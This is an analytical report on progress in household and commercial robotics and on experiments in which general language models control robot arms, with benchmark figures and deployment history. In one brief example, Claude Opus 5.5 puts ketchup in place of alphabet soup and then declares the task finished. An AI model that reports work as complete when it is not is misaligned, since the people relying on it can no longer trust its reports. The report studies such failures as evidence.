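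Two contests are too few to establish a trend, but so far BEHAVIOR looks like a coincident or lagging indicator of general AI. The lag may have shortened if coding agents can now use their software skills to improve household robots within months. Even then, progress on the chores would be a result of general AI rather than an early sign of it.

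## Robots in laboratories and in commercial use

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, rated robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It reported that in February 2026 robots were delivering restaurant meals and inspecting underwater pipes for paying customers, but none was folding a household's mixed laundry commercially. Benchmarks measure what a robot can do, but commercial use also depends on whether people will pay for it, trust it and allow it.

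### Epoch AI's ratings

Rivière and Denain looked at whichever robot did each task best, regardless of its shape. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which leaves out most industrial robots. For each task they examined success rates, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects. They then gave it one of five ratings:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
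- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do it commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

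| Rating | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | – |
| Validated in lab | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | – |
| Pilot deployment | – | – | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
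| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items | – | Work underwater |

Much of the evidence came from companies' own demonstrations, so Rivière and Denain assumed that a skill did not transfer unless someone had shown that it did. For example, one of Holson's challenges is using a key. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. When a company published no failure rate, Rivière and Denain inferred from years of commercial use that failures were rare. That inference is reasonable for an underwater vehicle that nobody can easily rescue, but weaker for a robot with staff nearby to help.

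The ratings also depend on the task definitions. The laundry task excludes anything that needs unbuttoning and allows the robot to take ten times as long as a person. The cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so it would stay near the bottom of the scale even if robots could fry eggs quite well.

They were arguably more lenient about navigation, too. No single robot could carry a person through a large building, using lifts and doors, but they counted the task as a pilot deployment because different robots already did most of the parts in airports and hospitals. They rated cleaning a whole kitchen "significant limits in lab". No single robot could do that either, although robots were getting close to a higher rating on two of its three parts. The difference is defensible because the navigation robots were working among the public, but the gap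 between homes and navigation is probably somewhat narrower than it looks in the table.

### Why navigation came first

Navigation tolerates small errors. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. Navigation also avoids the contact forces that, as Goldberg pointed out, simulators reproduce badly.

Robots that handle objects can work commercially if a company controls their surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but people have to stay out of its area, and it calls for help when it can't stow an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly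 99.9%. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims a 99% success rate for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed.

A robot needs less control over its surroundings when its task tolerates more error, and vice versa. A vehicle filming a pipe can work on the uncontrolled seabed because it doesn't need to touch anything. Warehouse picking tolerates less error, but the warehouse can be built around the robot. Hall's coffee test combines the two conditions in which robots do worst, because a stranger's kitchen isn't designed for the robot and leaves little room for error.

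Household robots also need to transfer their skills to new situations, which Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck, because families buy new pans and rearrange the furniture, whereas a factory can keep using the same parts. The best evidence that robots can cope comes from tests in bedrooms. After training on data from about 104 homes, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try. Unfamiliar rooms may therefore be less of a problem than objects in unfamiliar states, such as dishes with dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher, which nobody had tested.

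The robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can partly make up for this by running longer. A robot that is four times slower than a person and runs for 20 hours a day does as much work as a person does in five hours.

### Laundry and cooking

Laundry folding has the best reported figures of any household chore. Physical Intelligence reports a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. It took at least 10 times as long as a person to fold jeans and about 20 times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

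DYNA Robotics has the longest record of continuous work. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. DYNA says the robot worked at 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need about a minute, which suggests that either the fold is elaborate or DYNA's comparison underestimates human speed. In commercial use, the company's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

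Towels and napkins are uniform, unlike the mix of items in a family's laundry basket. None of these results meets the 2016 survey's shop-employee standard, but they suggest that robots have a good chance of meeting it for simple items before they can fold everything.

Cooking is much further behind. A system called Zippy, whose users include a chef with two Michelin stars, cooks meat on a hot plate at about 60% of human speed, but in its demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots have fried shrimp, made an omelette and assembled a peanut butter sandwich, though the sandwich took two and a half times as long as it would take a human. Apart from specialised appliances, no robot had made pasta or a salad by February 2026, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

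Mistakes also have worse consequences in cooking than in laundry. A robot that crumples a shirt can shake it out and start again, but one that drops a spoon while frying onions may ruin the meal or start a fire. A 95% success rate would therefore be useful for laundry but worryingly low for cooking.

### Robots in customers' homes

The best-publicised home robot of 2026 is 1X's Neo, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In July, 1X expected Neo to be in American homes at the end of the year, with operators steering it at first because it could not yet work fully by itself (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). That month, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described Neo's new hands, whose tactile sensing and force control address some of the hardware problem. Vargas thought Neo still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle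 everyday chores.

By late October Neo was on sale but still worked under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset, according to Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes it as shipping to US homes, but is a weak source for deliveries. There appears to be no independent test of how often a delivered Neo completes a chore by itself. Until there is one, its arrival in homes is better evidence of demand for such a robot than of its ability to do housework.

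At $499 a month, 1X probably can't rely on operators for long. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, the subscription would pay an operator for about 25 hours a month, or less than an hour a day, before covering any of the cost of the robot. Hiring cheaper labour abroad or having one person supervise several robots would increase the hours, but if the subscription has to cover many hours of chores, the robot will have to do most of them alone.

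Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000. A weekly professional cleaner at $175 a visit would cost that much in a little over two years. But buyers may tolerate fewer failures than this implies, since a robot with 90% reliability fails at one job in ten, and Moravec's customers rejected robots that failed far less often.

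Company videos are little help in judging how much a robot does alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten widely watched videos from six robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One had a partial label, five had none, and the tenth, from 1X, could not be checked. None indicated when a person was steering. Newman points out that even a robot that acts autonomously in a video may have succeeded only once in 100 attempts.

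### Driverless cars

Driverless cars went through the same stages earlier, so their record from first demonstration to paid service is much longer. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals, but driverless cars didn't enter paid service until decades later.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held prize races to speed up progress on driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles started a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won. In November 2007, six vehicles finished a race through the streets of a disused air force base, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Anyone extrapolating from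 these results would have expected robot taxis very soon.

Google began its self-driving project in January 2009 with leading engineers from the races, and was soon testing cars on public roads. The project became Waymo in 2016. In December 2018 Waymo started charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, at first usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a service there to the public with nobody in the driver's seat. Paid rides therefore began nearly ten years after the project started, and the driverless public service began nearly twelve years after.

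People in the industry had promised much faster progress.

| Promise | Made in | Promised for | What happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Volunteers rode with a safety driver in 2017; public driverless rides began in 2020 | 0 or −3 |
| Ford: a car without a steering wheel for ride services | 2016 | 2021 | Not by the end of 2025 | −4 or worse |
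| Elon Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Not by the end of 2025 | −5 or worse |

Brin kept his promise on time if rides with a safety driver count, though most of his listeners probably didn't have those in mind. The forecasts for self-driving cars were still too early, but they missed by less than those of the people who expected household robots in the 1990s, partly because cars could already drive themselves on some roads when the forecasts were made.

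Once Waymo's service worked, its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and, by one investor's account, 450,000 in December 2025, doubling about every six months on average. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described self-driving cars as widely deployed, although robotaxis still operated only in limited areas and people sometimes monitored them.

The driverless taxi was a leading indicator only in its timing. Waymo's public service opened two years before ChatGPT and six years before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Waymo built its cars for one job, and they carry laser scanners, use detailed maps that the company prepares in advance, stay within a set area and can receive advice from remote staff. None of this would help a machine write software or find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the language models that came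 next drew little on it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, writing in December 2026, still class robots that drive passengers as specialised.

Waymo's cars handle enough unpredictable situations to run a taxi service, although many people had expected driving to require something closer to general intelligence, since a driver has to guess what a child with a ball or a police officer waving an arm is about to do. Either these situations require less understanding than people thought, or a specialised system can acquire enough of it. Both possibilities weaken the coffee test as a sign of general intelligence, because a specialised robot might pass it too. Waymo's owners spent billions of dollars and more than a decade on a specialised driving system, which casts doubt on Hall's argument that a hand-built coffee robot would cost too much to be worth building.

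A commercial housekeeping robot would probably be better evidence about general AI than a robotaxi was. The tasks that robots did commercially in early 2026, such as warehouse picking and delivery, were simple enough for purpose-built systems, but for the hardest household and industrial tasks, every leading company started from a model with broad prior training. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with single-task specialists in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks. A housekeeping robot would not be conclusive evidence, because much of the models' broad training consists of robot data, and the companies still train them further on each difficult chore.

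### The work robots can do and what it costs

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers the whole US economy. It finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in some setting, but do only 0.3% of all job tasks at a competitive cost.

The researchers went through about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, and weighted them by working time and employment. For each physical task, they judged whether a robot could do it only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line, or also in a fairly orderly workplace such as a warehouse, or even somewhere unpredictable such as a street. The headline figure counts a task if a robot can do it in any of these:

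46% of working time is physical × 74% of that is within robots' abilities = 34% of working time

This is much more optimistic than Epoch AI's ratings, mostly because the settings differ. A robot that can clean a room rearranged to suit it would count towards the 34%, but Rivière and Denain would want to see it clean an ordinary home. Driving and warehouse jobs score high on Anthropic's index, while nursing and general repair score low even in highly controlled places. Nursing has much in common with the care work people want from home robots.

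The researchers arrived at the 0.3% by comparing what a robot and a person would cost per year for the same amount of work. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) explains that they included installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision as well as the robot itself. Welding shows why so few tasks qualify. A robot with a camera can weld, but the job also requires moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the results, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as a human welder. Robots compare much better with people in packing because they can do 97% of the work.

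Robots can do about 100 times as much work as they can do at a competitive price. Anthropic expects this gap to close slowly if prices follow their past trend, with the competitive share taking 40 years to reach 10%. 최 says prices have fallen by about 3% a year, and adds that a 20% fall would raise the share to only 0.8%.

The 40-year estimate depends heavily on how fast robot prices fall. At 3% a year, robots would cost about 30% of today's price after 40 years. At 20% a year, they would reach that price in about five and a half years. Mass production of humanoids might bring about this faster decline, and prices already vary widely, from $13,500 for a Unitree G1 to $130,000 for Figure's humanoid. Better AI would also reduce the cost of supervision, so the price barrier is partly due to the limits of current AI. The researchers also modeled faster progress, but their calculations hold wages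 and the content of jobs fixed, and a real transformation would change both.

Capability has also grown slowly. Over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. 26% of physical work is still beyond robots in every setting, and at this pace about 21% would remain so in 2036. The same rate implies that robots could already do nearly 30% of physical work in the mid-1970s, which suggests how loose the measure is when it counts any work robots can do in some setting.

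Anthropic also found that wages and employment fell more in the jobs most exposed to robots. This is some evidence that the index tracks real automation, although workers in those jobs are also less educated and lower paid than average, so other changes in the economy may have hurt them too. The capability and cost figures are less certain, because Anthropic produced them partly with its own model, Claude, and in some cases inferred what robots could do from examples of similar work. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude, which is precise enough to show that robots are not yet cost-effective for most of the work they can do.

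### What a deployment milestone measures

Without human help, a robot enters commercial use only after it has met five conditions: capability, reliability, price, regulation and demand.

Waymo's cars took years to get from a successful demonstration to commercial use. In October 2015, when Waymo was still a Google project, one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board, which showed that it could drive itself on at least some streets. It took five more years to make the cars reliable enough for a public driverless service, and California did not let Waymo charge for such rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Two months later, the state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. There was never much doubt that passengers would pay, but it is less clear whether the rides cover their full cost,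 since an owner with enough money can run a service at a loss for years.

A milestone such as "a million homes have a humanoid" depends on all five conditions, and the slowest usually determines when it is met. If it isn't met, a forecaster can't tell whether the robots lack intelligence or just cost too much. Anthropic's figures suggest that price alone could delay it long after robots could do the work. The milestone can also be met too early, because a remote operator can supply the capability the robot lacks, so sales of Neo could rise quickly while its AI stayed poor.

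Robot vacuums and lawnmowers together make up a $10 billion market because many people dislike those chores, so demand for them is hardly evidence of general intelligence. Anthropic's comparison with wages doesn't establish how much demand there is for household robots, since most people do their own housework for nothing. A family that values privacy or wants the kitchen cleaned every night may pay more for a robot than a cleaner would cost.

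| Milestone | What it mainly measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A robot does the chore once on video | Capability | One lucky attempt is enough |
| A robot does it 99% of the time in unfamiliar homes, without help | Reliability and transfer | A narrow machine might still do it |
| A robot does it for less than a cleaner charges | Price | A company may sell below cost |
| A million homes have the robot | All five conditions, usually the slowest | Remote operators may do the work |

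The second milestone is the most useful of these for forecasting general AI, especially if it covers several different chores. Checking it would require a log of every attempt, including when a person stepped in. DYNA's record comes closest, but its unaided run involved only napkins, and its figure for commercial work is the share of towels that passed inspection, which does not show how often the robot needed help.

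## Experiments with general-purpose language models controlling robots

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. Researchers found that it completed more tasks on a robot benchmark than any of 40 models trained to control robots, while the older GPT-5.5 failed almost every time. Unless OpenAI also trained Astra on robot data, its success comes from abilities it acquired for other purposes, and is therefore evidence about AI in general.

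### How direct control works

In direct control, the language model chooses the robot's movements itself, with no separately trained movement model in between. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used this loop for a robot with two arms:

1. The model receives the task, pictures from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and the current positions of both grippers as text.
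2. It replies with a target, such as where the right gripper should go in metres, which way it should point and how far it should open.
3. Ordinary software works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and the arm moves. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The model receives new pictures and a note of how far the gripper ended up from the target, and chooses again.

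The calculation in the third step, called inverse kinematics, is pure geometry. For a simple arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of length a, a forearm of length b and a target x across and y up from the shoulder, it is:

cos(elbow bend) = (x² + y² − a² − b²) ÷ 2ab

If both parts of the arm are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm across and 30 cm up, the right-hand side is zero and the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The software for real arms, which have six or seven joints, also has no information about mugs or cupboards, so the language model has to recognise the mug, judge its position from flat pictures and decide how to approach it. Zhang's team gave it no depth measurements and no ready-made command for picking things up.

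The loop is slow compared with human reflexes. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) found that in a similar set-up, each decision moved the arm for about half a second on average, during which the model saw nothing. Some other experiments also let the model write short programs, measure depth or get suggestions from a VLA, so they do not test direct control alone.

### The RoboDojo study

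RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls, folding clothes and plugging in a charger. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each task in simulation, and it succeeded in 22.5% of the trials. The public leaderboard lists 40 robot policies, which are models that turn what a robot senses into movements. The best of them, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.3%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials with the same instructions and software as Astra, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.9% in a smaller test.

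The overall score is an average over five kinds of task, and Astra's results varied enormously between them.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot policy for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% | 4% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% | 47% |
| Long sequences | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% | 20% |

Astra's strengths and weaknesses seem to fit Moravec's paradox. It solved equations with physical objects in 40% of trials, while no robot policy did. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which one policy did in 59% of trials. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the move, while one policy succeeded in 90% of trials.

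Folding clothes was one of Astra's better tasks. Its average score, with partial credit, was 76 out of 100, compared with 58 for the best of the four leading policies. Forecasters who chose laundry as a milestone because it seemed to require great dexterity might not have expected a language model to be better at it than at tube insertion.

Astra's three-point lead over DM0.5 is weak evidence, because Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the robot policies did not. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 is much better evidence, since both received the same text.

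Showing Astra how to do a task did not help. On 340 matched trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when it was given pictures and gripper positions from a successful attempt in a different layout, and to 12.9% when it was given a written description of one. Perhaps it could already plan the task but lacked the precision to carry it out, or perhaps it copied positions that were wrong for the new layout. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

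The team also tried Astra on real arms, but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a complete success. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show one way such movements could occur. Astra specifies a final position and the software chooses the path, so its commands can cause unintended violent movements. In 31 of 510 simulated trials, a wrist turned by at least 90 degrees in under a second.

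### Progress on physical arms

Later tests completed a full programme on real hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for Robocurve, a group that measures how well AI controls robots. The models used a pair of robot arms to attempt six RoboDojo tasks 20 times each, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Safety software limited how far an arm could move at a time.

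Leet's team fitted a trend to the models that set a new record when they came out, and found that the average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026 (95% interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). Leaving out any one of these models gives an estimate between 44 and 61 days.

The series covers only four months, or about two doublings, and the interval accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for the choice of these six tasks or these months. The score can't exceed 100%, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, already scored 48.4%. A model that kept to the trend would score 100% about eight weeks after Argon's release. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, so the two doubling times are hard to compare.

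The scores also include partial credit. In one task the robot puts three objects in a safe and closes it, and each of the four steps earns 25%. Complete successes were fairly rare overall, although the five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. In the hardest task, standing up bottles, the robots got one bottle upright in six of 180 attempts and never managed two. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own, which is a weakness.

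Leet and colleagues found that the models usually knew what to do next but ran out of actions before finishing. Much of the difference between strong and weak models came from grasping. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl. Stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check, while weaker ones often let go of a bowl they had caught.

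Speed and cost improved too, though not in the same model. The fastest version of Astra averaged 1.1 minutes and $4.51 per step. At those rates, putting three objects in a safe and closing it would take four or five minutes and cost about $18. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 38 cents per step but took over four minutes.

Models can succeed much more often when they have more time and freedom. Leet's team describes another experiment with the same type of arm, in which Astra could write programs as well as name targets. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks that included assembly, throwing and towel folding, but a task could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

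### Household chores in simulation

Chores usually require a robot to move around and use its hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from late November in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

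Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. The walking would be less impressive if a separate controller kept the robot balanced and the model only chose the route. Even so, the same models navigated much better than they handled objects, which is a familiar pattern.

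The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It had perfect results on a toy piano, an abacus and a task that required fitting a part onto a cart, so language models can do some tasks that require accuracy. The laundry result also shows that a milestone's wording can determine whether a model has met it. One version of Astra was good at folding clothes on a table with two grippers, but a newer version could not load a washing machine with a humanoid's hands.

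The BEHAVIOR benchmark allows a more direct comparison with a trained robot model on long chores. Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 of the 100 tasks in their 2026 entry. On those tasks, Astra had an average q-score (which gives partial credit) of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own VLA.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the team chose tasks on which the VLA was weak. They had Astra practise 27 tasks and kept those on which it did better in their trials or the VLA scored about zero. Across the whole benchmark, replacing the VLA on those 14 tasks would add about 0.07 to its score of 0.392:

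14 ÷ 100 × (0.639 − 0.108) = 0.074

Astra also had a lot of help. Before the test it practised in the simulator, where it could save a scene, retry a difficult step and check which goals it had met. It studied human demonstrations of the same chores and wrote itself instructions. During the test it received depth images and wrote short programs that called the robot's tools. The team thought improving these tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts. For example, their early position estimates, made from ordinary pictures, were off by centimetres until they switched to depth measurements.

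Astra did learn something general from the practice. In the last two days before the deadline, it succeeded on the first attempt in eight of 17 layouts it had not seen before. But a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated activity, and cost tens of dollars.

### Finding the target

A model trained mostly on text and images might control a robot well because it has picked up the habits of movement that VLAs learn from recordings, or simply because it is good at seeing where things are. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one part of Astra's set-up at a time. Each version made three attempts at 20 simulated tasks.

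| Change to Astra's set-up | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Choose joint angles without help from geometry software | 43% | 20% |
| Specify every small movement instead of a position to reach | 58% | 40% |
| Remove the wrist camera | 65% | 30% |
| Use sharper images | 65% | 83% |
| Correct movements that a VLA suggests | 90% | 97% |
| Decide when to let a VLA take over | 90% | 58% |

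With only 60 attempts per version, small differences such as the one between 90% and 97% could be luck. The larger differences suggest that Astra's performance depended more on sight than on movement habits. It did much worse when it had to produce the kind of detailed movements that VLAs learn, and much better when it could see more clearly. Sharper images and more reasoning also reduced its average error in locating objects from about 14 cm to 9 cm.

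An error of 9 cm is still too large for picking up a cup, so the robot depends on correcting itself. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed Astra's individual actions on 12 benchmarks and found that half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. Astra eventually recovered from 58% of its failures, but from only a third of those that involved aligning two parts. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.

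Du and colleagues attributed just 0.2% of failed actions to acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order. This figure is too low because they compared each action with what the model said it intended to do, which misses cases where the model misunderstood the task and then carried out its mistaken plan. Espinola and colleagues show an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and ketchup, then declared the task finished.

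On the full set of 120 tasks, Wu and colleagues achieved a success rate of 83%, compared with 43% for the best robot policy. Their method includes corrections to movements suggested by a VLA, so the 83% may overstate what Astra can do alone. On a real arm, the system succeeded in all ten attempts at stacking blocks and packing fruit, but in only two of five at washing dishes, where it had trouble finding a small tap switch. If accurate sight is the main limit, better general models and better cameras should both help. Wu's team doesn't expect sight to be enough for fine finger movements, touch or walking.

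### Whether better general models control robots better

Espinola and colleagues compared six language models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks such as putting a pot on a stove. Each model made 100 attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model produces before it answers.

| Model | Success, low effort | Success, high effort |
|---|---|---|
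| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six models made more successful movements when they reasoned more. Each model's abilities and training data are the same at every reasoning level, so this is fairly direct evidence that general reasoning helps with physical tasks. Opus 5 did no better with more reasoning, although it is a capable general model, and its successor outperformed it by a wide margin.

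General ability can also help a robot indirectly, when engineers build a VLA on top of a stronger vision-language model. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by connecting the same movement component to six vision-language models without changing those models' parameters. The largest, a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters, had the best average on every simulated benchmark. On a test that altered the objects or the surroundings after training, it succeeded 45% of the time, while none of the smaller models exceeded 31%. On one set of tasks, it did slightly better after ten demonstrations per task than a model with 2 billion parameters did after 50.

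The pattern is much weaker among the smaller models. On the test with altered objects or surroundings, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters averaged 23%, but a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 29%. On kitchen tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the models with 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 43% and 46%, and the DeepSeek model scored 55%. Size is only a rough measure of general ability, and the DeepSeek model also differs from the others in design and training.

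Better general models tend to make better robot controllers, but a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its robot score. Leet and colleagues tested nine models, all released within four months of each other, so their results can't show how strong the link is. Newer models improved at seeing, reasoning and using tools at the same time, so their robot scores would have risen whichever of these abilities mattered. A better test would compare the robot scores of a few dozen models with their scores on separate tests of reasoning and spatial perception.

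### Hidden robot data, tools and weak opponents

OpenAI might have trained Astra on robot data without disclosing it. If so, Astra's success would be weaker evidence of general ability and stronger evidence of the value of robot recordings. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that Astra's training data included material related to the benchmark.

Several findings make it unlikely that Astra simply learned to imitate robots. It was poor at choosing joint angles directly, and Wu and colleagues found that its movements spread over a wider area than those of a typical VLA. It also worked under conditions that no robot dataset is likely to contain. Zhang's team tested it on eight scenes in which it could already pick up the right object. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned all the camera images upside down, in six when they mirrored the images left to right, and in four when they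 reversed the signs of the coordinates.

This evidence doesn't rule out training on spatial tasks, such as estimating distances in pictures or manipulating objects in a simulator. Such training would improve the ability that seems to matter most without leaving any trace of robotic habits. Models from Google and Anthropic reached similar levels within about two months of Astra's release, so either general progress was enough or several companies trained their models on spatial tasks. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the training data.

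Tools and prompts may also account for some of the success. They can't explain why Astra did 25 times as well as GPT-5.5 with the same tools and prompts, unless the interface suited Astra particularly well, but they have a large effect on any single score. Wu's team raised Astra's success rate on their 20 tasks from 43% to 97% without changing the model. In Espinola and colleagues' tests, the arm moved only about two thirds of the distance the models specified, which probably hurt every model's performance. Scores from different experiments are therefore a poor basis for estimating a trend, and some of the apparent progress since earlier experiments may come from better software around the model.

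Whether a language model beats specialised robot policies depends heavily on which policies it is compared with. Yao and colleagues used EBench, a benchmark of 26 simulated tasks in homes, shops and factories. The competing policies had trained on 6,600 demonstrations of those tasks, while Astra had one annotated demonstration of each. Astra came third of nine with a success rate of 47%, behind policies with 55% and 49%. On the four tasks that required the most precision, its success rate was 11%, compared with 33% for the leader.

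On LIBERO-10 the specialists were much further ahead. Astra's best success rate there was 44%, while Yu and colleagues list 85% for π0, an older VLA that had trained on demonstrations of the tasks. Astra's advantage is in unfamiliar situations. When Yao's team changed the objects, backgrounds and wording all at once, every trained policy had its worst results, and Astra scored highest, at 46%. The same strength would help in Hall's coffee test, which is set in a stranger's kitchen, although making coffee also involves some of the precise handling at which Astra is weak.

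The most important comparison for forecasting is between older and newer language models, and it doesn't depend on how good the robot policies were. Astra was far better than GPT-5.5.

### The order in which the abilities arrived

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A year later, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that frontier models completed at most 5.5% of a set of 40 simulated robot tasks. Direct control became competitive with robot policies only in September 2026, when AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

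One would expect this order if physical skill arrives with general intelligence or after it, and the evidence differs by task. Astra and GPT-5.5 controlled the same simulated robot, so the model, rather than the arms or cameras, was the limit on stacking blocks or following an open-ended instruction. Progress on tasks like these looks like a coincident indicator, because it rises as general models improve.

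Inserting a tube or aligning two parts looks more like a lagging indicator. Trained policies did much better than Astra with the same simulated grippers, so better hands may not be what Astra lacks on these tasks either. The policies had learned from recordings of movement and also checked their progress more often. On EBench, Astra's typical command ran for 1.6 seconds before it received another image, while two of the trained policies chose new movements every second or every third of a second. Faster general models might therefore close part of the gap without any robot data.

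Although household robots have lagged behind AI's progress on exams and mathematics, capable ones could still arrive before AI transforms the economy, particularly if that transformation depends on physical work. But if general-purpose models keep supplying the abilities robots lack, the first sign of capable household robots will probably be a better language model, which forecasters will be able to test on software and research tasks before anyone uses it to control a robot in a home.
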